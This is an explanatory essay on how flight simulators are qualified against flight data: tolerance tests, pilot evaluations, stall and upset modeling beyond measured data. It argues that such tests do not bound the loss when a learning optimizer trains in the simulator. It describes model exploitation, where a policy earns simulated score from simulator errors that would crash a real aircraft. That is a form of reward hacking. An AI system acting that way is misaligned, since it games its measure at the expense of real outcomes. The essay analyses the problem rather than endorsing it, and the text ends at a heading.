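# Flight-simulator fidelity tolerances and worst-case search by optimizers

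## Simulator fidelity, optimizers and the argument in outline

A full flight simulator is a replica cockpit in which pilots learn to fly one type of aircraft. Airlines do much of their pilot training in these simulators. Before a regulator approves one, engineers run scripted maneuvers on it and compare the results with recordings from the real aircraft. Each difference must stay within a tolerance, the largest difference the regulator permits in that test. Pilots also fly the simulator and judge whether it behaves like the aircraft. Regulators call this approval "qualification."

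Engineers also use simulators of many kinds to train software. A learning program can practice a task in simulation far more often than a real machine could perform it, and without danger to anyone. The engineers then load the trained program into the real machine. There is an argument that tolerance tests give these engineers much less assurance than they give an airline, because the tests check the simulator in a selection of mostly ordinary flight conditions, while a learning program tends to end up wherever the simulated score is highest. That can include unusual conditions where the score is high only because the simulator is wrong.

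### How simulators came to replace the aircraft

The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a full flight simulator as a replica of a specific cockpit that includes the equipment and computer programs that represent the aircraft on the ground and in flight, a view out of the windows, and motion cues at least equal to those of a platform that can move in three independent ways. The core of the computer programs is a mathematical model of the aircraft. It takes the positions of the controls and current quantities such as speed, height and attitude, and calculates those quantities a fraction of a second later. The simulator repeats this step many times a second to simulate a flight.

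The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, gradually allowed simulators to replace aircraft, as the preamble to its *Advanced Simulation* (1980) describes. In 1954 air carriers gained permission to use a simulator for all but four of the maneuvers in a pilot's proficiency check. Computer-generated views came later, and amendments of December 1973 cut the time an airline transport pilot spent training in the airplane to about an hour and a half, which the pilot still needed to learn to land and to get the feel of the airplane.

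The 1980 rule made it possible to drop that remainder too. It had three main phases, each with stricter requirements for the simulator and more training credit in return. In the second phase, for instance, the simulator had to respond no more than 150 milliseconds later than the airplane would. In the last phase, an airline could do everything in the simulator except training in the parked airplane, the line check (an examination of the pilot on a regular route), and the experience that pilots build up on such routes.

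The FAA's reasons were mostly practical. A simulator can present wind shear or a blown tire on landing, which nobody would rehearse in a real airliner. US air carriers had had 67 training accidents since 1962, six of them fatal. The FAA estimated that full use of the plan would save over 73 million gallons of fuel a year. It also concluded from accident statistics that crews seldom crashed because they could not fly a particular maneuver. More often they failed to deal with an abnormal situation, and training in the airplane had to avoid those situations. By 2006, according to the FAA, most major air carriers did most or all of their training and checking in simulators. A simulator's qualification level, from A (lowest) to D (highest), determines how much of that work it can take over, up to 100 percent.

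The FAA did not expect such a simulator to match the aircraft in every condition. When a commenter on the 1980 rule asked it to accept "representative" programming, the FAA used runway ice as an example. A simulator maker could start from stopping distances measured on a dry runway and use other data to model a wet or icy one reasonably well. Exact duplication would require flight tests for every runway surface and contaminant, which the FAA considered impractical in many situations.

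### Learning to fly by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program improves at a task through repeated trials. Suppose an engineer wants software to fly an airliner's final approach on as little fuel as possible. The *state* is the aircraft's situation at one moment, including its height, speed, pitch and distance from the runway. An *action* is a setting of the elevator and the throttle. After each action the program receives a *reward*, a number the engineer defines, such as a small penalty for each kilogram of fuel and a large bonus for a gentle touchdown in the right place. Training changes the *policy*, which is the rule for choosing an action in each state.

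Training begins with a poor policy. The simulator runs a batch of approaches with it, the learning program adjusts the policy to make actions that led to high total reward more likely, and the simulator runs another batch. Any procedure that searches like this for the policy with the highest simulated score is an optimizer. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) surveys robots that learned in simulation and describes simulators that run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors. The successes it lists include policies that outperformed human champions at drone racing.

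It is possible to see exactly where the simulator enters the score. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is a theoretical paper on inexact simulators, including learned simulators, in which a neural network predicts the next state in place of physics equations. It gives the value of a policy π as

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a. R is the reward, and F counts how often the policy reaches each combination of state and action, with later visits weighing less than earlier ones. The engineer fixes R, so the simulator affects only F, by determining where each action leads. An error in the simulated physics therefore changes a policy's score by changing which states the policy appears to reach. Dividing F by its total gives the policy's visit distribution. A set of tests also has a visit distribution, since each test passes through only certain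 states.

### Accurate over which states?

Fidelity is how closely a simulator's output matches the behavior of the real aircraft. It can be assessed only over a defined set of states, which the US rules define at least in part. The eCFR's *Flight Simulation Training Device Initial and Continuing Qualification and Use* (2006) requires that a pilot fly a list of tasks and confirm that the simulator represents the aircraft "within the normal operating envelope".

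An example with invented numbers shows why the qualifier matters. Suppose the conditions that the approach simulator can represent are divided into 1,000 cells. In 999 of them, its descent rate is wrong by 10 feet per minute. The remaining cell is very slow flight with the nose high, where the real wing has stalled but the simulated wing keeps producing lift, so the simulator understates the descent rate by 2,000 feet per minute.

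| What is flying | Share of time in the faulty cell | Average error, feet per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot on ordinary approaches | 0 | 10 |
| A survey that visits every cell equally | 0.1% | about 12 |
| A policy that spends half its time in the faulty cell | 50% | 1,005 |

All three rows describe the same simulator. The average error depends on both the simulator and the visit distribution, so it is incomplete when quoted without the distribution. The worst-case error is the largest error over all states and actions in a stated set. It is 2,000 feet per minute whoever is flying, but falls to 10 if the set excludes the faulty cell.

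The policy in the last row could score very well, because in simulation it floats toward the runway with the engines near idle and burns almost no fuel. In a real airplane it would fall short of the runway, perhaps fatally. This is model exploitation, where a policy gains score from the simulator's errors by behaving in a way that does worse in reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines it as a reversal of ranking, in which one policy scores higher than another in the simulator but lower in the real environment.

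The research literature uses both average and worst-case error, and one is a poor guide to the other. Aljalbout and colleagues define the error in a simulator's dynamics as an average over states and actions from the real environment. The safety bound in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the maximum over every state and action. Aljalbout and colleagues also distinguish the simulator's error from the performance gap, which is the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. In the example, a policy that never flies slowly with its nose high has a small performance gap even if the simulator's worst-case error is very large. A policy that spends most of its time in the faulty cell can fail in reality even if the simulator's average error on ordinary approaches is very small.

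### The argument in five steps

1. Qualification checks a simulator on a chosen set of maneuvers and tasks.
2. Outside that set, the simulator may be wrong.
3. An optimizer selects policies by their simulated score, whether or not any test covered the conditions in which they earn it.
4. The visit distribution of the optimized policy can therefore differ greatly from that of the tests.
5. A pass on the tests therefore does not, by itself, bound the loss, meaning the amount by which the policy's real score falls short of its simulated score.

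The regulations list the objective tests and the tasks that pilots must fly. Engineers have to determine whether a simulator is wrong outside those tests and tasks one simulator at a time. A lack of flight data does not prove a fault, since the eCFR lets the FAA accept predicted data and data from engineering simulations, and these may be quite good. Optimizers work by selecting according to simulated score.

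When a policy visits different states than the tests do, it follows mathematically that passing the tests puts no bound on the loss. Take two versions of the approach simulator, identical except that one has the faulty cell and the other has correct physics there. If no test enters that cell, both versions pass with the same results, so an engineer cannot tell from the results which version is in use. In the faulty version, a policy that floats through the cell lands safely and earns a high score, though it would crash a real airplane. In the correct version, the same policy falls short of the runway in simulation, and training steers away from it. The engineer can bound the loss only by making a further assumption. Flight models rest on physical laws, and the forces on a wing mostly change gradually with speed and angle, so a close match at one speed is some evidence about nearby speeds.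 If the engineer can quantify how gradually the forces change, a bound may follow for the region where the assumption holds, though stall is one of the places where it is weakest.

The argument leaves the most room for disagreement about how far an optimized policy strays from the tested conditions and how much it loses there. An optimizer exploits a simulator error only if the search reaches the error and the error raises the score. If the simulated airplane performed worse than the real one in the nose-high cell, training would steer the policy away from that cell, and the policy would at most miss an opportunity. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that policies can do well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies and simulator-specific corner cases". But they also report legged robots, robot arms and racing drones that work in the real world after training in inexact simulators,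 and they argue that a simulator need not replicate reality exactly, because a policy can be robust to the differences. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that reversals of ranking are close to unavoidable when the set of policies is large, but grants that small, rare ones are unlikely to matter for safety in practice. A loss without a proven bound may still be small nearly every time, and the five steps do not establish how often it is large.

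### Qualified for what?

Regulators qualify flight simulators to train people. The US rules in the eCFR apply to devices used to meet training, evaluation and flight-experience requirements for flight crew, and each simulator's Statement of Qualification identifies the tasks it covers. An airline that wants to use a simulator to meet pilot-training requirements beyond its existing qualification must obtain an additional qualification, in which a pilot evaluates the areas not previously evaluated.

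Outside aviation too, people validate a simulator for a stated purpose and should reassess it for a new one. The US Department of Defense (DoD) requires the models and simulations behind its decisions to be accredited "for a specific intended use". It has a separate manual, *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), for simulations that support operational and live-fire tests. Training an algorithm is a new purpose for a flight simulator, so an engineer who cites the simulator's qualification as evidence that the algorithm will fly safely is using it for something its issuers did not examine.

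The argument is therefore not a criticism of pilot training, which also has protections that an unattended training run lacks. The FAA wrote in 1980 that the most sophisticated simulator can be of little value without an experienced, well-trained instructor, and it required yearly instructor training that covered the simulator's limitations. It also kept the line check and line experience in the real airplane. Under the current rules, an instructor who discovers a discrepancy in the simulator must log it. If a student found that the simulated airliner could keep flying at an impossible speed, the instructor would probably log the flaw, whereas an optimizer that found it would use it to raise the policy's score, and training would continue.

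## How a flight simulator is tested against flight data

The FAA's *14 CFR Part 60* (2016), a consolidated text of the rules as amended in March 2016, sets out the American procedure for qualifying a simulator. The applicant, called the "sponsor", is usually an airline or a training center. It must show that the simulator has the required equipment and passes both the objective tests against aircraft data and the pilots' evaluation, which the rules call subjective tests. A later FAA version has the same provisions on reference data and the sponsor's paperwork, except for the name of the responsible office.

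### Where the reference data come from

The reference data must include the aircraft manufacturer's flight-test data. The sponsor may add data from flight tests by someone else if those tests followed a proper plan. For each maneuver, the FAA wants the plan to state the pilot's control inputs, the weather, the starting conditions, the airplane's weight and center of gravity, and anything else an engineer would need to recreate the flight in the simulator. Engineers may correct known calibration errors in the recordings if they explain how, but may make no other adjustments. The FAA says it has had to refuse submissions from inexperienced data gatherers, who often provide irrelevant or badly labeled recordings.

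Flight-test data do not exist for every test. The FAA can also accept predicted data, operating manuals, and results from an engineering simulator, which the manufacturer uses to develop the airplane. The FAA's rules include an illustrative "roadmap", a table in which a manufacturer recommends a data source for each test. Three of the tests listed there have no flight-test data, including the airplane's response to an engine failure just after take-off.

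When the reference data come from the manufacturer's engineering simulator, the permitted difference is generally 40 percent of the flight-test tolerance. The FAA explains that the training simulator runs the same models, so the results should be nearly identical, apart from differences caused by such things as computer hardware and the order in which the programs run. Passing this test shows that the training simulator faithfully reproduces the manufacturer's model. Evidence that the model matches the airplane has to come from flight tests, and the FAA requires the engineering simulator to start from models that flight tests have fully validated.

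Airlines often begin training crews months before a new airplane enters service, when the final data are not yet ready. The FAA can then grant an interim qualification based on predicted data backed by a limited set of flight tests. The interim qualification normally expires after two years, and the sponsor must apply for full qualification within a year after the manufacturer releases the final data.

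### The test guide and the replay

The sponsor assembles a Qualification Test Guide, which documents every objective test. Each entry contains the purpose of the test, the starting conditions, instructions for running it by hand and automatically, the tolerances, a copy of the aircraft data, and the simulator's result. The FAA also requires a list of every quantity that the test procedure "drives" or "constrains", meaning that the procedure sets the quantity from outside instead of leaving the model to compute it. For example, in one test of engine failure on the runway, the engineer may feed in the thrust recorded in flight if the simulated engine differs from the one on the test airplane.

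The automatic version is typically an open-loop test. An engineer sets the simulator to the weight, flap position, wind and temperature of the test flight. A program then replays the test pilot's recorded control inputs while the model computes the airplane's motion. Finally, the engineer plots speed, pitch and other relevant quantities over the recordings from the airplane to compare them. The FAA requires automatic testing for Levels C and D, but a person must also be able to run every test manually.

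A replay is a demanding test because errors accumulate. If the simulated elevator is slightly too effective, the nose rises too far, the airplane slows down and its height drifts from the recording, with no pilot to correct it. In a closed-loop test, where a pilot reacts to the simulator as it runs, the pilot's corrections can hide such an error. But only a closed-loop test can show whether the simulator needs the same corrections as the airplane.

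Most tests require a *time history*, a continuous plot of each quantity during the maneuver. Some allow a "snapshot" of a single moment if the airplane was in a steady condition from 4 seconds before that moment until 1 second after it. When an entry gives two tolerances for a quantity, the sponsor may normally use the looser one. A tolerance given only as a percentage is normally a percentage of the largest value in the quantity's normal range. If that value is 50, a tolerance of 10 percent permits a difference of 5, even when the true value is 8.

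The comparison also involves judgment. According to the FAA, a simulator fails a test when its results "clearly fall outside" the tolerance. If the simulator cannot match the airplane throughout a time history, the sponsor must justify the difference by comparing related quantities. When the FAA's evaluators find a problem with a result, they may repeat the test, allow a change to the test guide, or qualify the simulator at a lower level.

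### A normal take-off

For example, the normal take-off test (1.b.4) requires the sponsor to have recordings of two take-offs. In one, the airplane is near its maximum take-off weight, with its center of gravity in the middle of the permitted range. In the other, it is light, with its center of gravity toward the tail. If the airplane has more than one approved flap setting for take-off, the two flights must use different ones. Each recording runs from brake release to a height of at least 200 feet.

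The FAA allows a simulator to differ from the airplane by up to 3 knots in airspeed, 1.5 degrees in pitch (the angle of the nose above the horizon), 1.5 degrees in angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and 20 feet in height. In airplanes where the air pushes back on the pilot's controls, the force on the control column must also match within 5 pounds or 10 percent. The table compares invented readings from an airplane and a simulator a few seconds after lift-off.

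| Quantity | Airplane | Simulator | Difference | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspeed, knots | 152 | 154 | 2 | 3 |
| Pitch, degrees | 13.0 | 14.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Angle of attack, degrees | 9.0 | 9.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Height, feet | 60 | 74 | 14 | 20 |

The simulator is within tolerance at this moment, but it has to stay there for the whole recording. If its height is wrong by 2 feet for 44 seconds and by 24 feet for one second, the run is out of tolerance, even though the average difference is only about 2.5 feet.

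### Shorter and gentler tests

Test 1.b.8 covers an engine failure just after take-off. The recording runs from 5 seconds before the failure until 5 seconds after it, or until the airplane has rolled to 30 degrees if that happens sooner. Nobody touches the controls. For safety, the test pilots may fly the test at altitude. The FAA allows the simulator's rates of rotation to differ from the airplane's by 2 degrees per second or 20 percent. A constant roll-rate error of 2 degrees per second would add up to a bank error of 10 degrees after 5 seconds.

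This test ends before any recovery. Test 1.b.5 covers an engine failure during a take-off that the crew continues, and follows the airplane to at least 200 feet. It uses the tolerances for the normal take-off and adds tolerances of 2 degrees for roll, 2 degrees for sideslip and 3 degrees for heading. Together, the two tests check the airplane's immediate response to the failure and one recovery by a test pilot, but not a late or mistaken recovery.

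Many tests of the controls use moderate movements. To check how the controls feel, an engineer displaces them by roughly 25 to 50 percent of their full travel and measures how they swing back. The test of roll response uses about a third of the available travel, and the test of the rudder uses about a quarter. Other tests use small inputs typical of a pilot's corrections on an instrument approach, which turn the airplane at only 0.5 to 2 degrees per second. The tolerance for these tests is 0.15 degrees per second or 20 percent of the peak rate.

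Some tests approach or reach the limits of the controls or the airplane. On the ground, engineers move the controls to their stops, and in flight one sideslip test uses nearly the maximum allowable rudder. The emergency descent test takes place near the airplane's maximum operating speed. On computer-controlled airplanes, several tests check the functions that stop the pilot from flying too fast, too slowly or too steeply. Simulators that train pilots in full stalls need additional tests. But no test on the FAA's list measures how the airplane responds in flight to rapid reversals of a control from stop to stop. A learning program might try such reversals in the first minutes of training, although a pilot would have little reason to make them.

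### How many tests for a Level D simulator?

For a jet simulator at Level D, a count of the FAA's list gives 119 entries.

| Subject | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 25 | Taxiing, take-off, climb, stopping |
| Handling | 52 | Control forces, stability, landings |
| Motion | 10 | Movement of the platform, vibration |
| Visual system | 20 | Field of view, contrast, brightness |
| Sound | 11 | Noise at idle, in cruise, on approach |
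| Response time | 1 | Delay between control input and cues |

The number of tests varies between airplanes, since some entries apply only to equipment such as a head-up display. Several entries require more than one run, such as the windshear entry, which consists of four tests. The 77 entries on performance and handling test the flight model, except for a few that check only the controls on the ground. The other 42 concern what the pilot sees, hears and feels. In the response-time test, for instance, the motion system and the instruments may lag the airplane by at most 100 milliseconds and the visual display by at most 120. The 1980 rule allowed 150.

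More than a third of the list is irrelevant to training a program that reads the simulator's state directly, because such a program does not need an accurate view out of the window.

### What pilots judge

A pilot chosen by the sponsor and qualified on the airplane flies every listed task that applies to the simulator's level. These tasks include steep turns, recoveries from unusual attitudes, landings without flaps, rejected landings and emergency descents. The sponsor then signs a statement of the pilot's verdict on the simulator within its normal operating envelope, noting any exceptions. The FAA also sends its own pilot. The qualification can exclude a task, such as a circling approach, that nobody has tested subjectively.

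These flights are closed-loop tests, and they take the simulator through maneuvers and system failures that have no reference recording. A pilot can notice that the simulator is too easy to land even when every plot is within tolerance. However, the pilot compares the simulator with the airplane from memory, and there are no numerical limits. The pilot also tries to fly each task properly, so an error that shows up only after a strange sequence of control movements is unlikely to appear during a steep turn or a rejected landing.

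### What is repeated in later years

After a successful evaluation, the FAA-approved results become part of the Master Qualification Test Guide. The sponsor must rerun all the appropriate objective tests every year and do a functional check within the 24 hours before any use. The FAA also evaluates each simulator at intervals it sets for that simulator, and may do so at any time without notice.

The yearly tests are mainly meant to detect changes in the simulator. The FAA encourages sponsors to plot each new result over the one from the initial evaluation, which should make the effect of a worn part or an unintended software change easy to see. It suggests no tolerance for this comparison, but expects someone to investigate any difference that ordinary variation between runs cannot explain. Some tests, including the measurement of the visual field of view, are not repeated after the initial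 evaluation.

Repeating the tests adds little information about conditions that the original tests left out. The standard that applied at the initial evaluation normally applies to all later ones, so a simulator that qualified before May 31, 2016 can keep its older set of tests. A sponsor that changes the flight model has to update the guide only where the change affects a test or another part of the guide.

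### What a pass asserts

For a test with a time history, a pass within tolerance can be written as

|x_sim(t) − x_air(t)| ≤ τ

for every recorded moment t and every quantity x that has a tolerance. Here x_sim is the simulator's value, x_air is the value from the airplane, and τ is the tolerance. In the take-off test, the largest height error along the recorded take-off is at most 20 feet. The formula puts no limit on the error during a take-off at another weight, with another flap setting or with different control movements.

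Other kinds of test constrain the simulator less. A snapshot test limits the error at only one moment. The level acceleration test compares only the time the airplane needs to gain at least 50 knots, with a tolerance of 5 percent, so a simulated airplane that accelerates too slowly at first and too quickly later could still pass. For some quantities the FAA requires only the "correct trend", which means that the simulator must change in the right direction, with no numerical limit. The reference data are also imperfect. Where evaluators accept an explanation for a mismatch, the formula does not hold at every moment.

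A time-history test limits the simulator's worst-case error, but only along one trajectory. The flight tests do not average the error over a stated visit distribution, so the term "average-case", which people sometimes use to contrast such tests with a worst-case guarantee, is misleading. In the yearly sound tests, however, the average difference from the original sound levels may not exceed 2 decibels.

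"Typical-case" is a better description because it refers to how the regulator chose the trajectories. The FAA requires tests at weights and centers of gravity "typical of normal operation", and it describes the subjective tests as a check on how the simulator performs over a typical period of use. Engine failures and emergency descents are rare in airline service, but the word still fits them because they are typical of what crews practice in a simulator.

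### Where the tolerances come from, and tuning to pass

The FAA's general reason for having tolerances is that mathematical models and reference data are often inexact. The figures reflect what it finds acceptable for validation, and it warns readers not to confuse them with the tolerances to which manufacturers build simulators. It does not derive the individual numbers. For example, its list of tests includes no reason why take-off height may be wrong by 20 feet rather than 10 or 40. The rules also contain no estimate of how a 20-foot difference would affect a pilot's training, let alone a trained policy.

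Manufacturers adjust their models to match flight data. In its guidance on new airplanes, the FAA says that the manufacturer should make any model changes needed for an acceptable "proof of match". The test guide must name the source of the data that engineers used to modify the basic aerodynamic model. Such adjustments are normal because wind-tunnel tests and calculations rarely give exactly the right drag.

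If engineers adjust a model until it reproduces a recorded take-off and then test it against the same take-off, a pass mostly confirms that the adjustment worked. A match with a flight they did not use for the adjustment would be stronger evidence that the model can predict. The FAA's requirements for flight-test data treat programming and validation as parts of one test program and do not reserve any maneuvers for validation alone. But the FAA forbids programming a simulator so that its model is "correct only at the validation test points". Sponsors therefore cannot legitimately patch the model for each test, although the rules do not list the other points at which an evaluator should check it.

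### What helicopter research found

Helicopter engineers have studied whether a simulator that meets the tolerances is close enough to the real machine. Pavel, in *On the Validation of Helicopter Flight Simulators Operating in Emergency Procedures*, points out that the mathematical model of an aircraft is never fully accurate and that motion and visual systems have physical limits. White, Perfect and colleagues, in *Progress in the Development of Unified Fidelity Metrics for Rotorcraft Flight Simulators*, argue that confidence in a simulator used for design, testing or training depends on being able to quantify its fidelity.

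European researchers examined the tolerances in JAR-STD-1H, an earlier European standard for helicopter simulators. They found the standard comprehensive and challenging, but their sensitivity studies showed that the effect of the tolerances depended heavily on the maneuver and on the kind of error in the model. A serious fault that exceeds a tolerance in one maneuver may stay within it in another. The researchers were unsure whether meeting the standard guarantees that a simulator is sufficiently like the real helicopter.

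Researchers have also changed a baseline helicopter model in several ways and had pilots rate each version against the original, first in a simulator and then, for some of the changes, in a real helicopter with adjustable handling. The ratings, and how pilots adapted their control strategy, depended on the task and on how aggressively the pilot flew. This matters for the argument about optimizers because it suggests that a single tolerance cannot be right for every style of flying, even among human pilots.

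Some hazards have no numerical test. A helicopter that descends into its own downwash can enter a *vortex ring state*, in which it sinks rapidly and responds poorly to added power. Sotiropoulos-Georgiopoulos, Payan and colleagues report in *Evaluation of Vortex Ring State (VRS) Onset and Entry Fidelity* that neither the FAA nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has objective requirements for how a simulator should represent the onset of this state. Both rely mainly on subjective assessment.

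These results are evidence against treating a passed test as proof that a simulator is accurate in general. They do not show that approved helicopter simulators train pilots badly. They also do not apply directly to airliners, which have their own list of tests and whose wings are easier to model than a rotor.

### The regulators' case

Regulators have to rely on a sample of flights, and on a model that connects them, because there are too many possible flight conditions to test them all. Ten speeds, ten altitudes, five weights, three centers of gravity and six flap settings make 9,000 combinations, not counting control inputs. The FAA also notes that flight-test data are expensive and often unavailable for technical reasons.

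The tests also check one another, because they all run on the same model. Suppose that the simulator of a twin-engine airliner has 2,000 pounds too much thrust from each engine and 4,000 pounds too much drag. With both engines running, the two errors cancel and the normal take-off looks right. When one engine fails, half the extra thrust disappears while the extra drag remains, which leaves the airplane 2,000 pounds short. An airplane's rate of climb is approximately

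speed × (thrust − drag) / weight

At 150 knots and a weight of 150,000 pounds, the simulated airplane would climb about 200 feet per minute too slowly. The tolerance in the test of climb on one engine is 100 feet per minute or 5 percent of the rate of climb. An airliner climbs slowly on one engine, so the looser limit is 100 feet per minute, and the simulator would fail. To pass many tests like this, a model has to be right for roughly the right reasons, which is why a list of 77 entries can be informative about flights that are not on it. Passing them does not rule out a fault that appears only in conditions that none of the tests cover.

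The FAA also notes that simulator manufacturers routinely build aerodynamic models before flight-test data are available and compare the two afterward. It reports that the results have become "increasingly consistent" and calls the techniques dependable and accurate when experienced people use them. This answers part of the worry about tuning, since manufacturers can't adjust a model to data that do not yet exist. But the FAA gives no figures for the agreement, and it draws its conclusion only for simulators at Levels A and B, the two lowest.

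## Where flight data run out, and what pilots learn there

A flight simulator has to calculate a result in every condition its controls can reach, including conditions no test pilot has flown. Its aerodynamic model usually relies on tables, where the program looks up numbers for the airplane's current situation to calculate the forces that lift, slow and turn it. Engineers have to fill every cell, and they have much better evidence for some cells than for others.

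Two of the model's main inputs are angle of attack and sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the airplane from one side of the nose. Plotting one against the other shows where the model can be trusted.

### How engineers fill in the tables

*Dynamics Modeling and Simulation of Large Transport Airplanes in Upset Conditions*, a NASA and Boeing study by Foster, Cunningham and colleagues, describes where the aerodynamic data for an airliner usually come from. Engineers take wind-tunnel measurements without sideslip up to angles of attack just beyond the stall, where the airflow separates from the wing. They usually measure the effects of sideslip only up to the angle of attack that sets off the stall warning, and only for as much sideslip as a crosswind landing involves. Because the data tables need an entry for every combination of the two angles, engineers have to estimate the entries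 where both are large.

The table below is a rough version of the resulting map, with invented boundaries for an airliner that stalls at 12 degrees.

| Angle of attack | No sideslip | 5° of sideslip | 15° of sideslip | 30° of sideslip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35° | Extrapolated | Extrapolated | Extrapolated | Extrapolated |
| 15° | Wind tunnel | Extrapolated | Extrapolated | Extrapolated |
| 10° | Flight test | Wind tunnel | Wind tunnel | Extrapolated |
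| 5° | Flight test | Flight test | Wind tunnel | Extrapolated |

The FAA's *FSTD Evaluation and Qualification for Upset Prevention and Recovery Training (UPRT) Tasks* (2018) assigns a level of confidence to each region. Confidence is high where the model agrees with flight-test data, even if the data come from flights outside the qualification tests. It is moderate where the values come from a wind tunnel or another reliable prediction method, and low where engineers have extrapolated, which the FAA calls a "best guess". The flight-test and wind-tunnel regions together form the validation envelope, although the FAA sometimes uses that term for the whole map.

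There are two common ways to extrapolate. Engineers can continue the last trend in a straight line, or they can hold the last value constant. Foster and colleagues examined a training simulator that did both for the pitching moment, which is the tendency of the air to turn the nose up or down. If C(α) is the pitching-moment coefficient at an angle of attack of α degrees, the simulator used approximately

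C(α) = C(20) + k × (α − 20) for α between 20 and 30

C(α) = C(30) for α above 30

where k is the slope of the straight line. Compared with wind-tunnel measurements, this made the simulated airplane too stable in pitch between 20 and 30 degrees and not stable enough above 30. The simulator also held the effectiveness of the elevator constant above 20 degrees, whereas in the wind tunnel it declined. A pilot in a deep stall would have had far more control over the nose in the simulator than in the airplane. This simulator was representative of those that the FAA had approved for training crews, so it is a real example of a model that passes its tests and is badly wrong elsewhere.

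### Accidents beyond the map

Loss of control was a leading contributor to fatal airline accidents in the 1990s. When NASA and Boeing analyzed such accidents, they found that airplanes had gone far outside the normal flight envelope and well past the stall, into conditions where engineers know little about the aerodynamics. According to Foster and colleagues, simulator models were typically inaccurate in these conditions because regulators asked for very little beyond the normal envelope and manufacturers did not normally take measurements in upset conditions.

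NASA then tested small models of an airliner at angles of attack up to 85 degrees and sideslip angles up to 45 degrees. The rudder lost about two-thirds of its effectiveness by 30 degrees angle of attack, so a simulator that ignored this loss would make the rudder about three times too effective at that angle.

Pilots could also easily leave the well-modeled region with ordinary controls. In this airliner, the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, came on at about 11 degrees. Pulling the column fully back could hold the airplane at about 25 degrees. With the center of gravity far back, pilots in NASA's simulator got past 40 degrees by deliberately misusing the controls with aggressive movements. Test pilots in real airplanes have seldom gone that far, even when demonstrating stalls.

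The wind-tunnel data brought the simulator's stalls closer to those recorded in flight. But small models underestimate lift near the stall, and when NASA repeated the same motion forty times in a wind tunnel at high angles of attack, the forces varied from one cycle to the next. The improved simulator also did not model the airplane's structural limits outside the normal envelope, so the simulated airplane could survive a maneuver that would break a real one.

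A map of two angles also leaves out other variables that affect the forces, such as how fast the airplane is rotating and the position of the flaps. The effect of roll rate was nearly linear at 4 degrees angle of attack but highly nonlinear at 40 degrees. A simulator can therefore be at a point on the map that is well supported by data and still be wrong because the airplane is rotating unusually fast.

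### The 2016 rule on stalls and upsets

In 2010 Congress required US airlines to train pilots in recovering from stalls and upsets. An upset is an unintended departure from normal flight, such as a bank of more than 45 degrees or a nose more than 25 degrees above the horizon. Many simulators were not good enough for this training. The FAA's *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards* (2016) explains that earlier stall tests had mostly checked the airplane's stall speed and covered little of how it handled afterward. Since March 2019, airlines have been able to use a simulator for this training only if the FAA has evaluated it for that purpose.

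For full-stall training, the model must now extend at least 10 degrees beyond the angle of attack at which the airplane stalls. The simulator manufacturer CAE objected that this was unnecessary in some cases, since a pilot who recovers correctly reduces the angle at once. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, generally supported the requirement but noted that Colgan Air Flight 3407 had reached 13 degrees beyond the stall in 2009.

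The FAA kept the limit at 10 degrees. It pointed out that the Colgan airplane reached its peak angle only after the pilot had made wrong control movements for about 30 seconds, and that a training session should not normally continue that long after a trainee's first mistake. The limit allows for several seconds of mistakes. The FAA based the model's range on where supervised trainees are likely to go, so the limit is poor evidence of how far the model must extend for an optimizer that nobody stops.

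#### What counts as good enough data

The FAA prefers a stall model that the airplane's manufacturer built from flight tests, but does not require one. Some manufacturers no longer exist, and others do not support simulators of their older airplanes. Flight tests can also be too dangerous. The airliner manufacturer Embraer told the FAA that testing some full stalls requires a safety device, such as a tail parachute, and that deploying it changes the recovery. The FAA therefore accepts models from other companies and models based on analysis. Where a flight test would be unsafe, it also accepts results from an engineering simulator.

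The FAA originally described the required behavior after the stall as "type representative". The simulator has to match the particular type of airplane up to the stall, including warning signs such as shaking, but after the stall it needs only to behave as that type plausibly might. The final rule replaced the phrase with "exemplar", which it defined as specific enough to the airplane for the training to achieve its objectives.

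A real airplane may roll 10 degrees to the left in one stall and 20 degrees to the right in the next. The FAA considers the exact amount unimportant as long as the trainee lowers the angle of attack before dealing with the roll. But if the airplane tends to roll, the simulator has to roll too, so that the trainee practices resisting the urge to correct the roll first. *Behind the Scenes* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that the FAA's proposed specification also included some randomness, because no airplane stalls the same way twice.

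This standard is sensible for teaching one recovery procedure, but it would be poor for an optimizer, which might find a policy that works only for the particular roll in the model.

The French manufacturer Dassault commented that flight-test data might not exist for some stalls, and that extrapolating from partial data could produce behavior very different from the airplane's. For simulators that had already qualified, the FAA then dropped its proposed objective tests of stalls in cruise and turning flight and instead required an expert pilot to evaluate those stalls. It also allows a data supplier to declare a model's limits so that the simulator can be restricted to certain stalls. The training company FlightSafety International asked about liability if a stall model based on engineering judgment proved inadequate. The FAA answered that simulator makers already combine such judgment with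 known physics in many conditions that were not flight-tested, and that the results had been satisfactory.

#### Expert pilots

Recorded data are scarce after the stall, so the FAA relies heavily on expert pilots. The expert must normally have stalled a real airplane with the same type rating, the license qualification for a group of similar airplanes. Experience in another simulator does not count, even one already qualified for stall training. The FAA can make exceptions for old airplanes if no suitable pilot is available.

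The expert can fly the model in an engineering simulator instead of visiting every training simulator if objective tests confirm that each training simulator runs the model correctly. The evaluation does not have to be repeated every year if the model stays the same. The FAA advises the expert to concentrate on the configurations and ways of entering a stall that instructors are likely to use, so the evaluation, like the ordinary tolerance tests, is based on the expected training.

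Owners of older simulators may not know how far the data extend. In *Estimating the Validated Training Envelope of Simulators*, Viitanen (2017) examined a Super King Air 300 simulator that its manufacturer no longer supported. He used the source code and software documentation to find the range of the aerodynamic data, then compared the simulator with available flight-test data to find which part of that range they supported.

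### What the instructor sees

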